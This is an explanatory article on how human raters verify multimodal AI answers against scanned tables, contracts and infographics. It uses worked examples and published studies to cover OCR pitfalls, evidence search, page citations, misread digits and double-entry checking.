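# Checking AI answers against scanned documents, tables and infographics

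## What a rater has to check, and in what steps

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images as well as text as input. People give these models scanned contracts, tables from annual reports and infographics, and ask questions about them. The model's answer is made up of claims, which are single statements, such as a number, a quotation or a total, that a reader can confirm or refute using the document. A rater is a person who decides whether the answer is right. Raters include crowdworkers, trained annotators and specialists in the document's subject.

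### Who does the checking

Much of this work feeds the training of models. A developer shows raters two or more answers to the same question and asks which is better. The ratings then train a reward model, a second model that scores answers and whose scores guide the further training of the first. In the standard set-up, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe it in *MM-RLHF* (2025), the reward model gives each answer a number r, and training lowers the quantity

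−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Nothing in the formula records why the rater preferred it, so a rater who looked in the wrong column moves the scores exactly as much as one who looked in the right one. Zhang and colleagues also train their reward model on the raters' written reasons, which puts some of that information back.

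Careful ratings take time. More than 50 annotators worked for two months to produce the *MM-RLHF* data, which has over 120,000 ranked pairs covering images, videos and safety prompts. A single image question with long answers took more than eight minutes on average. Careful raters also disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students label every item independently, and discarded 15% of the items because their preferences conflicted. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) got better agreement by telling its expert raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions. That instruction suits a description of a photograph better than an answer about a table, where the only error may be one wrong digit.

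Some raters judge answers one at a time instead of comparing them. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), for example, annotators say whether each answer is correct, separately for text, audio, images, video and documents.

Other raters review data that software has already extracted from documents. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a language model extracted examples from research papers, and 16 students then reviewed the test set alongside the original PDFs and rewrote or removed faulty examples. Reviewers for *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, saw the extracted question on the left of the screen and the source document on the right. For *MuISQA* (2025), five people reviewed a model's answers to questions about scientific articles. Each person had 200 questions, half of which no one else reviewed.

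People who build test sets do a closely related job, because they decide the gold answers, which a dataset records as correct and uses to score models. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) had remote workers write questions about 12,767 page images and had a second worker answer each question without seeing the first answer. For *SEA-Vision* (2026), a benchmark of documents and signs from Southeast Asia, annotators confirm that every name, date and amount in a question and its answer is visible in the image, and that the answer follows from the visible text alone. To select annotators, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave 20 annotators from a data vendor the same trial documents and kept only those who made no errors.

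### Five kinds of claim

Take the following table, which is invented.

| In thousands of dollars | Three months 2025 | Three months 2024 | Six months 2025 | Six months 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,820 | 4,580 | 9,310 | 9,075 |
| Operating income (loss) (note 1) | (412) | 156 | (731) | 298 |

Note 1: excludes restructuring charges of 95 in the three months ended June 2025.

A model could make at least five kinds of claim about it:

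- a copied number: six-month revenue in 2025 was $9,310 thousand;
- a quotation: note 1 contains the words "excludes restructuring charges";
- a computed figure: three-month revenue was $240,000 higher in 2025 than in 2024;
- a count: two of the four operating figures are losses;
- a statement that something is absent: the table gives no figure for net income.

All five are true, but they require different checks. A quotation is right if the wording matches, but a copied number can match digit for digit and still be wrong if the answer gives it the wrong row, column or scale (the multiplier that applies to the printed figures).

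Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2022) collected 16,558 questions about pages from financial reports for *Towards Complex Document Understanding By Discrete Reasoning*. Finance experts wrote most of the questions, and the dataset gives a rough idea of how common each kind is for this sort of document. For 7,141 questions, the answer is one continuous stretch of text, either a number or a phrase, and for 2,082 it is several separate stretches. Another 6,958 (42%) need arithmetic, and 377 need a count. The mix reflects what the experts chose to ask, so it may not match what users ask a model.

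Zhu and colleagues store the scale separately from the number. In one of their examples, the sum is 1,320 + 1,731 = 3,051 and the scale is millions, so the answer is 3,051,000,000. The scale often has to come from outside the cell. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025), which works with related financial tables, describes a report whose column headings state that the figures are in millions of dollars.

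For questions that ask for a count, the annotators of *TAT-QA* (2021), the dataset Zhu and colleagues started from, recorded the items counted as well as the total. A rater needs the same list. To confirm an answer of "two losses", for example, the rater has to find both losses, written as (412) and (731) because accountants put negative numbers in parentheses, and then check that there are no others.

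Claims that something is absent from a document are awkward to check, because no single cell or line can confirm them. The rater has to look everywhere the missing item might be. That takes a second with a two-row table, but the documents in the *DocScope* benchmark (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) average 51 pages, and 78 of its 1,124 questions (about 7%) have no answer in the document. In MMLongBench-Doc, an earlier benchmark of the same type, the share is 20.6%, according to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026).

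### Scans, text layers and OCR

A rater with a long document will naturally want to search it, but this works only if the file has a text layer, which is machine-readable text stored as characters with their positions. A PDF exported from a word processor has a text layer, while a scanner stores a picture. *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, explains that the content of a scanned document is images, so nobody can search it, select words in it or have software read it aloud.

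Optical character recognition (OCR) gives a scan a text layer by converting the image of text into characters, but it makes mistakes. Adobe's Acrobat Pro, the program in W3C's example, lists characters it may have misread as "suspects" for a person to correct one at a time. W3C also tells authors to check all the converted text. This full check matters because a program can misread a character without flagging it.

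The text layer can be useless even when the page looks fine. Derek (2020), a contributor to a web accessibility mailing list, described a scanned document that passed two automatic accessibility checks although its underlying text was gibberish. That text was also attached to areas of the page unrelated to the visible paragraphs, so a search in the file would return nothing, or something in the wrong place.

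*DocVQA* gives a rough measure of how often a search misses text in a scan. Mathew and colleagues ran a commercial OCR program over their pages, many of them typewritten or handwritten and most from between 1960 and 2000. The recorded answer appeared as an unbroken string in the output for 87% of the test questions. A search for the exact answer would have failed for the other 13%, in some cases because the program misread characters and in others because it put the words in a different order. Newer software on cleaner pages should do better, but a failed search in a scan is still poor evidence that the words are missing.

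*MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that can occur when software turns a table image into text: rows and columns become misaligned, layered headings collapse into one, cells go missing, and shading is lost. The output may still be a well-formed table. A rater who checks a claim against the extracted text instead of the page image is comparing one machine's output with another's.

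### The five steps

A rater checks every kind of claim in the same five steps, except that a copied number or a quotation skips the fourth. The steps are shown here for the claim that three-month revenue was $240,000 higher in 2025 than in 2024.

1. Locate the evidence region, the part of the page that settles the claim. The rater finds the revenue row and the two cells under the three-month headings.
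2. Read the characters. The cells contain 4,820 and 4,580.
3. Interpret them: which row, which column, which period, which unit, and does a note apply? Both figures are three-month revenue, in thousands of dollars. Note 1 belongs to the operating row and does not affect them.
4. Compute, if the claim needs it. 4,820 − 4,580 = 240, and 240 thousand dollars is $240,000.
5. Judge. The amount and the direction both agree with the claim, so it is true.

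An answer might also falsely claim that operating income for the three months of 2025 was $412,000. The rater finds the right cell and sees the right digits, which a search for "412" would also find. The claim fails at the third step because the brackets around the figure mean it is a loss.

Adult literacy researchers broke this kind of work into steps long before there were AI models to check. Campbell, in *Development of the Survey Instruments*, an account of the 1992 literacy survey of American adults, defines the use of numbers in documents as locating quantities while screening out related but unneeded ones, repeating the search until nothing is missing, integrating the pieces, inferring which operation to perform, and performing it. For the international survey that followed, Statistics Canada and OECD's *Learning a Living* (2005) lists features that make a task harder, including more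 conditions to match, more answers to supply, and inferences needed to connect the wording of the question with the wording of the page. It also rates tasks by how plausible the distracting information is. In the invented table, any cell in the revenue row could plausibly be mistaken for any other.

Both surveys rely on legible print and ask people to produce an answer. A scan may be hard to read, and the rater usually has the model's answer on screen before starting. Reading the scan and judging the answer therefore need separate steps.

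The closest published counterpart for models is *DocScope*. Feng and colleagues require a model to name the pages, mark the regions on them, state the facts it took from those regions and then answer. They score each stage separately. *MERIT* also separates the calculation. Its evidence score is 2 × matches ÷ (cells cited + cells needed). If a model needed the two three-month revenue cells but cited one of them and a six-month cell, it would score 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5, whatever its final answer.

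### Why small slips add up

If a rater does each of the five steps correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes at one step don't affect the others, the rater will get all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Nearly one check in four will contain a mistake. To get all five right 95% of the time, the rater would need to be about 99% accurate at every step.

The 95% is an assumption, chosen to show the multiplication. For comparison, people who answered *DocVQA*'s test questions matched a recorded answer exactly 94.36% of the time. Those people were doing whole lookups with no arithmetic, and they were answering questions, not checking someone else's answers.

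In practice, errors at different steps are not independent. A faint or crowded page makes the evidence harder to find and the characters harder to read, so errors tend to fall on the same items. With five steps at 95% accuracy each, the share of checks free of error can range from 75%, if no two errors fall on the same item, to 95%, if they all fall on the same 5% of items. The 77% from simple multiplication is therefore close to the worst case.

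That calculation treats each step's success rate as fixed, but the rate depends on what the previous step produced. A rater who uses the six-month columns by mistake can read 9,310 and 9,075 correctly, subtract correctly, and get $235,000, which makes the true claim look false. Jiang and colleagues measured the same dependence in a model that answers questions about images of financial tables. It got 57.8% right from the image alone and 79.8% when given the correct supporting facts. A second model, with an image encoder trained on documents, got 72.2% and 79.6%. Most of the first model's disadvantage arose before any reasoning began, and both models still got about a fifth of the questions wrong when given the correct facts.

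Dependence can also help. $235,000 is suspiciously close to $240,000, and an attentive rater will go back and look at the column headings again.

A rater can make a slip and still reach the right verdict. For example, a rater checking the false claim about operating income of $412,000 might read the six-month column by mistake, find (731), and correctly reject the claim because the figures don't match. Models do something similar quite often. Only 29% of the answers that GPT-5.4 got right in *DocScope* came with a complete chain of evidence, which was the best rate of any model tested, and for 19% the evidence was completely unreliable. These percentages shouldn't be applied to people, but a rater who only has to say "right" or "wrong" can easily be right by accident, and the verdict alone won't show it. For much the same reason, *XL-DocBench* (2026) records the supporting pages for each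 question. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a system missed the page, used the wrong evidence on it, or ignored a condition in the question.

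## Finding the evidence in long and dense documents

People rarely get a question about a document wrong once they have the right page. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* tested this with 500 questions about a collection of 800 PDFs, some of them scans. People who were given the relevant pages answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, while those who had to find the pages with a keyword search engine answered 82.2% correctly.

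These people were answering questions rather than checking a model's answers, and they had 800 files to search, while a rater usually has one. A rater also knows the answer being checked and can search for it. But every question in the study had an answer somewhere in the files, whereas a rater may be looking for the source of a claim that has none. The 99.4% is also slightly inflated, because the benchmark's makers had gone back over the questions that no model and no person got right, and had replaced or extended a few per cent of the recorded answers.

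The people who searched failed to find the right document on 2.2% of the questions, and found the document but not the page on another 4.6%. More often (9.4%), they cited a correct page but still gave a wrong answer. People who were given the pages made almost no errors of this kind, which suggests that they weren't simply reading errors. In some cases, the question needed two pages and the searcher had found only one. The study attributes the difference to attention, since people make fewer slips when they are already looking at the right place.

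Half of the searches took between one and four minutes, with a median of two. Answers that took less than a minute were right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those that took more than ten minutes. Difficult questions take longer, so the difference doesn't mean raters should hurry, but a rater who has searched for ten minutes has reason to trust their verdict less.

### What a keyword search finds

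The search engine in that study searched OCR text, and matching words from the question was a poor way to find the evidence. In the median case, 4,125 of the collection's 18,619 pages contained at least one word from the question. Matching two-word phrases cut that to 24 pages but missed 14% of the evidence pages. Three-word phrases cut it to one page but missed 49%.

A rater can do better by searching for the answer itself, because "9,310" appears on far fewer pages than "revenue". But the search has to match the printed form. Suppose the invented table from the previous section is in a 50-page half-year report, and a model's answer gives six-month revenue as $9.31 million. A search for "9.31" finds nothing, because the table prints the figure as 9,310 and gives the scale in its heading. A search for "9,310" also fails if the OCR program misread a digit. The rater then has to skim the headings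 for the income statement and read down its columns, which is the only option in a scan with no text layer.

Some evidence contains no words to search for. The answer to one question in the study is Minnesota, the state that scored highest for its cycling policies, but the document shows the scores only as shades of blue. Another answer is a handwritten amount in a table of event expenses.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, measured how often a text search would go wrong in this way. They had models check each claim twice, once against the page's OCR text and once against its image. When only one of the two checks confirmed the claim, it was the image check in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The image check was right in 77% to 87% of these disagreements. They attribute this to stamps, handwriting and table structure that OCR leaves out. But missing text can't be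 the whole explanation. In a separate sample of claims that the text check rejected but the image check confirmed, 66% of the supporting quotations were in the OCR text word for word, and the text check had missed them.

### Skimming against the clock

When a search fails, people skim. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurately people can answer questions after a brief look at a long article. Crowdworkers first read a multiple-choice question and its four options. They then had 40 seconds to skim an article of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words or use the browser's search, and five more seconds to choose an answer. They got 48.2% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

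The task was easy for readers without a time limit. Those who read the whole article first agreed with the gold answer 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped determine that answer. On a sample of the questions, the majority choice of three new readers was correct 93.5% of the time.

The 48.2% makes skimming look worse than it is, because the question writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most skimmers got wrong. Pang and colleagues also included control questions that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line. The same workers scored 83.8% on those, so they still got about one in six easy lookups wrong. Accuracy on the main questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which suggests that practice helps, though the project also dropped some weak workers between rounds. The workers were skimming clean text on a web page,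 and people skim tables differently from prose.

More time doesn't always lead a reader to the right answer. *LongBench v2* (2024) gave experts difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. On legal documents they spent a median of 13.1 minutes per question and got 53% right. On questions that drew on several documents they spent a median of 6.1 minutes and got 36% right. The questions require reasoning as well as search, and their writers had to revise any that were too easy. The experts could also answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, so some of the failures are people giving up, and raters paid by the item would probably give up sooner.

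Raters may also skim the model's answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track which words people read while comparing two model responses. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. This finding is about responses, not source documents, but it means a rater may never look for the evidence behind a claim in the last sentence of a long answer.

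### Stopping at the first match

In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays or lesions in medical scans, people miss targets more often when targets are rare. They also tend to stop after finding one target and so miss a second. Raters checking a model's claims against a document are in a similar position, because false claims are rare if most claims are true, and it is natural to stop searching after finding a plausible match. However, these experiments did not study people reading documents, and a page of figures, unlike an X-ray, has headings and an order.

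Repeated figures make this worse. Suppose a half-year report gives revenue of $9,310 thousand on its highlights page, in the income statement and in a note. The note adds that $400 thousand of it came from a business the company sold in May. A model's answer gives revenue from continuing operations as $9,310 thousand. The rater finds that figure beside the word "revenue" on the highlights page and accepts the answer. The correct figure is $8,910 thousand, which the rater could work out only from the note.

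The datasets Qian and colleagues used record one evidence page per question, so they ran software over each document to find other pages with nearly the same wording. The software added 505 pages for 2,058 questions. Two annotators checked 76 of those pages and agreed that 60.5% carried fully equivalent evidence. The sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 49% to 71%), but it suggests that a page that looks like a second source for a claim often lacks fully equivalent evidence.

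When evidence is split across pages, people may find one correct piece and miss the rest. One participant in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* had to say whether a sodium reading was within the normal range, and found the reading but not the separate page with the reference range. Another had to name the largest penalty in a court case and gave the second largest, probably after skimming the list. With keyword search, people answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when the evidence lay on several pages of one document, and 72.0% when it lay in several documents. The first figure is within the margin of error of the 82.2% for all questions, so only the questions that spanned several documents were clearly harder. When people received all the pages, they got 100% and 98% right, respectively, so they had little trouble combining the evidence.

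### What a page citation settles

Many systems now attach a page number to each claim, which saves the rater a search only if the number is right. Qian and colleagues asked six models questions about 150 multi-page documents, many of them scans, and required page citations. They automatically compared each cited page with the pages known to hold the answer. Depending on the model, 45% to 61% of the citations failed this check. All 2,468 of the failing claims contained the recorded answer, so the error appeared to be in the page number.

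The automatic comparison was too harsh, and Qian and colleagues used human annotators to measure by how much. They first ran several model-based checkers over the 2,468 citations. Two annotators then independently judged the 914 cases where at least one checker disagreed with the automatic label. Each annotator saw only the claim and an image of the cited page. They agreed with each other on 89% of the first batch of cases and 84% of the second. Qian and colleagues left the disagreements unresolved and excluded those cases from the scoring.

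The audit sorted the 2,468 citations as follows:

- 1,909 were real errors, and in 240 of these the page supported part of the claim but not all of it;
- 450 (18%) were sound citations that the automatic comparison had wrongly marked as errors, which Qian and colleagues call label noise;
- 109 divided the annotators.

It's easy to miss when a citation supports only part of a claim. If a model cites the invented table for "three-month revenue rose to $4,820 thousand because of new contracts", the table contains the figure but not the reason. Qian and colleagues count this as an error because they require a citation to support the whole claim.

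AtomCite, the system under test, checks a claim against both the OCR text and the page image, as described earlier, and usually goes with the image result when the two disagree. Only the cited page counts towards the verdict. If the claim fails there, AtomCite searches up to two pages on either side for a better page to suggest. The table compares AtomCite with two alternatives, with ranges covering three families of models.

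| Method | Wrong citations detected | Sound citations rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| AtomCite | 97.3–98.6% | 5.4–12.3% |
| OCR text only | 99.7–99.8% | 43.8–49.3% |
| Text and image, in one continuous chain of steps | 87.2–96.3% | 10.0–16.9% |

The text-only method catches nearly every wrong citation because it rejects so many citations, including almost half of the correct ones. A rater who relied on the text layer alone would also risk rejecting correct citations.

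AtomCite's detection rate is inflated because 1,554 of the 1,909 errors are cases that no checker disputed, which every method gets right by construction. AtomCite missed roughly 8% to 15% of the other 355 or so, and every miss was a case of partial support. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the annotators examined only 50 of the undisputed cases. They found all 50 to be real errors, but up to 7.3% of the undisputed cases could still be sound citations. In that worst case, AtomCite's false-alarm rate would be 24% to 30%, still well below the 55% to 60% for text alone.

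If a citation holds up, the rater knows that the information is on the cited page, but not where on the page. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also records its evidence by page, and acknowledges that this can't reveal when someone has taken the wrong field from the right form. Highlighting the exact region would help catch that mistake. A sound citation also doesn't rule out a note elsewhere that changes the meaning, like the one about the business sold in May. When the answer is a count, one page can't show that the list is complete.

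A failed citation doesn't show that the claim is false, because the evidence may be on another page. When AtomCite suggested a replacement page for one of the real errors, the suggestion was among the known evidence pages in 51% to 59% of cases. Qian and colleagues consider that a lower bound, since their list of evidence pages is incomplete. A rater should therefore record separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the document does, which requires a search.

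### "Not found" and "not there"

To check a claim that something is absent from a document, a rater has to search the whole document. At ten seconds a page, that takes about eight minutes for an average document in *MMLongBench-Doc* (2024), which has 47.5 pages. The material for a single question in *XL-DocBench* can run to 2,303 pages, which would take more than six hours. The recorded answer is "none" for 218 of its 1,519 questions. Few raters will look at every page. Most will search for likely words, check the likely sections, and conclude that the item isn't there, even though it could be on a page they didn't check.

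How much that matters depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of a model's claims of absence that are false, meaning that the item is in the document after all, and let d be the chance that the rater's search turns up an item that is there. If the rater accepts every claim for which the search finds nothing, the share of accepted claims that are false is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

Suppose 30 of 100 claims of absence are false and the search finds existing items 80% of the time. The rater catches 24 of the 30 and accepts the other 76 claims, of which 6, or 8%, are false. If the search finds only half of the existing items, the figure rises to 18%. If the rater searches a scan with no text layer by typing a word into the search box, the detection rate is zero and the figure stays at 30%, so the empty result carries no information. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows that a rater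 has to know both how often claims of absence are false and how often the search finds existing items before "not found" can count as "not there". When false claims of absence are rare, raters will accept fewer of them in total, but they will miss a larger share if the finding about rare targets also applies to documents.

When a complete search finds nothing, a checker still has to decide whether the document supports "none" or "zero", or only "not answerable". In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, a corrected version of the earlier benchmark, Zhang (2026) reviewed 208 questions whose recorded answer was "not answerable" to see when "none" or "zero" would also be right. Under Zhang's test, they are right if the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. For example, a street photograph shows three cars, a box truck and no bicycle, so the document supports the answer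 "no bicycles". But if a paper has no Figure 10, nobody can say that Figure 10 contains no red bars. Similarly, if a survey of media use in Nepal never mentions Beijing, it gives no number for Beijing and so does not support an answer of zero. Only 14 of the 208 questions passed the test.

It is hard to be sure that a set is empty. One of the questions that failed was to name another two companies in a slide deck whose contacts have phone numbers. The answer was treated as an empty set through two rounds of review, until an automatic check found one more contact with a number. Zhang now requires such a check before accepting that a set is empty.

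Dataset builders don't always apply that much care. In *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (2023), about 13% of the questions have no answer in the document. Most questions went to a second worker, who answered them from scratch, but the unanswerable ones did not. Linguists with doctorates had written most of those, and the team trusted their quality. Linguists later reviewed the test questions, but in the training data, usually only one person had checked that an unanswerable question had no answer.

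## Reading small print and comparing numbers and quotations character by character

After finding the right cell or sentence, the rater reads it and compares it with the model's answer. This takes a second or two when the page is clean and the text is a comfortable size, but many scans have small, unclear text. Even when the text is perfectly legible, people comparing two copies of the same figures miss some differences.

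### What makes characters hard to read

A rating tool can make small print harder to read by shrinking the page to fit the screen. On a page 11 inches tall, digits in 8-point type are about 0.08 inches tall, or about 23 pixels in a scan at 300 dots per inch. If the tool shrinks the page to fit a panel 700 pixels tall, each digit is five pixels tall, compared with the seven that old dot-matrix displays typically used. At five pixels, a 3 and an 8 may differ by a pixel or two of grey.

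Zooming in helps if the tool still has the scan at full resolution. If someone shrank the image before loading it, zooming only makes the same few pixels bigger, and the rater needs the original file.

Compression can also damage the characters. JPEG smudges their edges, which can close the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Another method, used for black-and-white scans, stores one picture of a character and reuses it wherever a similar shape appears. If the software treats a 6 and an 8 as the same shape, the scan shows a sharp but wrong digit. In 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox scanners were doing this. Zooming in can't reveal the error, because the scan itself no longer matches the paper.

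In old documents, a 3 and an 8 can be hard to tell apart, because fading breaks the strokes of an 8 and heavy ink fills the gaps in a 3. Handwriting varies by country as well as by person. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, so an American reader may mistake it for a 7.

A tilted page makes it easy to read the wrong row. On a scan tilted by one degree, a seven-inch line of print rises or falls by about 9 points, almost the distance between two lines of 8-point type. A rater who reads straight across the screen starts in one row and ends near the next. Curved pages can mislead both raters and models in the same way. For *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2026) had multimodal models transcribe early twentieth-century tables of vehicle registrations in American counties. On one warped page from Texas, the model gave counties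 the wrong values, although an earlier version of the system, which used older models, had got that page right.

Some characters stay unreadable at any magnification, so the rater can't confirm or refute a claim that depends on them and needs a way to record that. A guess is weak evidence because the model's answer has already suggested a reading to the rater. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues similarly require their model to leave an unreadable cell blank and never work out the number from the surrounding totals.

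### Misread digits that still look right

The table shows some common confusions, using figures from the invented half-year report.

| Confusion | On the page | In the answer | Does the answer look wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 9,310 | 9,810 | No, it is only 5% too high |
| 1 and 7 | (731) | (737) | No, the loss is less than 1% too large |
| 9 and 0 | 298 | 208 | Probably not, although it is 30% too low |
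| Two digits swapped | 4,820 | 4,280 | Not on its own, but revenue now seems to have fallen from 4,580 |
| Comma and decimal point | 9,310 | 9.310 | Usually, because it is 1,000 times too small |
| A dropped digit | 4,580 | 458 | Usually, because it is about ten times too small |

A digit's position matters as much as its shape. Reading the 3 in 3,100 as an 8 more than doubles the number, but the same mistake in the last digit of 9,313 adds only 5. A point in place of a comma isn't always an error, because a German report would print 9,310 as 9.310.

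Software makes the same kinds of mistake. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues report that Textract, Amazon's OCR service, returned "900 234" for a cell containing 909 in a 1923 table from Michigan. The extra number makes this error easy to notice, but 900 alone would have looked plausible.

Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, and accountants use this to test for swapped digits. In the table, 4,820 and 4,280 differ by 540, which is 9 × 60. Misreading a single digit changes a number by a multiple of 9 only if a 9 is read as a 0 or a 0 as a 9. When two readings of a cell disagree, the test therefore suggests which kind of error to look for.

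### Comparing by eye and typing again

Researchers who enter questionnaires or clinical forms into a computer face the same problem as raters and have compared several ways of checking. In visual checking, a person looks back and forth between the paper and the screen. In double entry, someone types the data from the paper a second time and the computer lists the differences.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or typing the data once. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once. Because of these errors, 66% of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistent a questionnaire is, and some values were off by more than 0.40.

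Later experiments found a smaller gap. About 100 people took part in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), which also tested reading the figures aloud. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, reading aloud alone left twice as many, and reading aloud with a partner left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues planted errors in the records of 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method.

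Some of the difference may be because the students in 2011 were checking data they had typed themselves, while those in 2019 were looking for errors that someone else had planted. The figure of 30 is also unstable, because a ratio can become very large when one group makes almost no errors.

Working slowly does not make up for a worse method. In *Full speed ahead* (2016), Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues timed 154 students who used the same four methods. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.14, which was not statistically significant and would explain about 2% of the differences in accuracy. The least accurate students had spent very little time, but many students found every error, which left little room for a stronger correlation. The sheets were entirely legible and the sessions free of distractions, so people checking scans will probably do worse. This study and the experiments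 of 2015 and 2019 are so similar that they may share participants, so they shouldn't count as three independent results.

A second check can also catch more errors when a different person does it. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, had two operators type data from 560 clinical forms, and found 358 errors in 104,720 fields. Double entry caught 88.3% of the errors when a different operator retyped the data and 69.0% when the same operator did. Reading aloud caught 59.5% with a different operator and 39.9% with the same one. Double entry took 74.8 hours in total and reading aloud took 57.9.

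Retyping exposes errors that comparing misses, plausibly because the typist has to read each digit in turn and a computer makes the comparison. Someone who compares 4,820 with 4,280 by eye only has to decide whether they look the same, and they nearly do, since they contain the same digits and have the same first and last digit. With retyping, an error survives only if the second typist makes the same mistake. This is more likely if the same person types the number both times, since someone who misread a faint 3 as an 8 may well do so again.

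Double entry can still fail when people resolve the differences between the two sets of entries. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two sets match each other, sometimes by adding a new mistake. They suggest checking each mismatch against the original sheet, and perhaps giving that job to a new person. Similarly, when the model's output differs from the human transcription, Bäcker-Peral and colleagues return to the scan and change the recorded value only if the scan shows it is wrong. Some of the differences were human typing errors.

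A rater can use the same method by typing the number from the page and then comparing it with the answer. This is not fully independent if the rater has already read the answer, but it makes them look at each digit and takes only a few seconds. Professional transcription costs $6.14 to $8.24 per scanned page, according to Bäcker-Peral and colleagues, so it makes sense to retype only the figures that the answer uses rather than whole tables.

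### Error rates in clinical data

Clinical research gives a broader picture of how often people make mistakes when copying data. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a review published in a journal in 2025, pooled error rates from papers dated 1978 to 2008. The team found 93 suitable papers and kept 84 after removing outliers.

| Method | What happens | Pooled error rate | Range across studies |
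|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | People find values in patients' records and copy them out | 6.57% | 0.70–27.84% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads characters or marks from forms | 0.74% | 0.02–3.58% |
| Single entry | One person types from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry | Two people type independently and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% |

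The error rate for abstraction is more than 20 times the rate for single entry. People who type from a structured form know where each value is, while people who abstract a record have to find the value and decide what it means. A rater's work is closer to abstraction, which suggests that misreading characters causes only a small share of a rater's errors. But few of the studies were controlled experiments, and differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The scanning figures also come from software that is at least 18 years old.

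Double entry leaves far more errors than multiplying the two typists' error rates would predict. If two typists independently made errors in 0.29% of fields, both would be wrong in the same field about once in 119,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is about one in 700. Some of the gap may arise because the rates come from different studies, but two people can also misread the same unclear character in the same way, and when their entries differ, the third person can choose the wrong one.

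The review gives no separate error rate for checking by eye. Garza and colleagues do cite rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields, and they conclude that looking over scanned data is probably less effective than automatic checks during entry.

### How many errors a scanned table may contain

Bäcker-Peral and colleagues tested their system on 285 vehicle registration tables with 37,636 cells, and 95.4% of the cells matched the human transcription exactly. The rest had errors that a checker might have to find: 1.4% had no value where the transcription had one, and 3.3% (1,238 cells) had a wrong value.

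A wrong value is harder to spot than a missing one because it often looks like the values around it. Half of the wrong values were within about 5.5% of the correct one, roughly the error from reading 9,310 as 9,810. Only one in twenty was off by more than about 25%. Empty cells also need checking, because the model sometimes filled them with invented numbers during development.

All the wrong values were in 115 of the tables, which averaged about 11 each, and the other 170 tables had none. If the errors had fallen at random across tables of equal size, only about 1% of the tables would have been error-free. A rater who finds one wrong cell should therefore check the rest of that table closely. A few correct cells in one table are weak evidence that the next table is correct.

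If a second person checked all these tables and caught errors at the rates Kawado and colleagues measured, they would miss about 500 of the 1,238 wrong values by reading aloud and about 145 by retyping. These estimates are rough, because Kawado's operators were looking for human typing errors, and a model's errors may be easier or harder to notice.

Errors on this scale may do little harm to a statistical analysis. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues ran eight regression models on both versions of the data, and the main effects kept the same sign and significance. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, found that double entry removed errors but had a limited effect on the estimates of infection and drug efficacy. But raters often check a claim that rests on a single cell, where errors can't average out. Bäcker-Peral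 and colleagues recommend further checks wherever the exact value of every cell matters. Their tables were all machine-printed, so their error rates may not apply to handwriting or badly damaged pages.

### Quotations

Errors in quotations are easy to miss because readers are good at predicting words. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) explains that reading is largely automatic, which makes it easier to skip over errors. Readers often skip short, common words. When people cross out every "t" in a passage, for example, they miss it more often in "the" than in rarer words. A missing "not" is easy to overlook for the same reason.

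The Learning Scientists describe an experiment that compared silent reading, reading aloud, and reading in a deliberately awkward font. The font was meant to slow readers down and leave less room for automatic processes. They recommend reading aloud, but their advice is for people revising a single text, and a rater has to compare two. When the students in the 2019 experiment compared data sheets with a spreadsheet, reading aloud on their own worked better than visual checking for only one type of data.

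Suppose a scanned contract contains this invented sentence:

> The supplier shall replace defective parts within 30 days of written notice.

A model's answer quotes it like this:

> The supplier may replace defective parts within 30 days of written notice.

The altered word turns a duty into an option. Some checks catch it and others don't:

- Reading both sentences for their general sense can easily miss it, because both are fluent and on the same subject.
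- Searching the file for "replace defective parts" finds the passage but doesn't expose the error.
- Searching for the whole quotation finds nothing, which is a warning, though a weak one in a scan.
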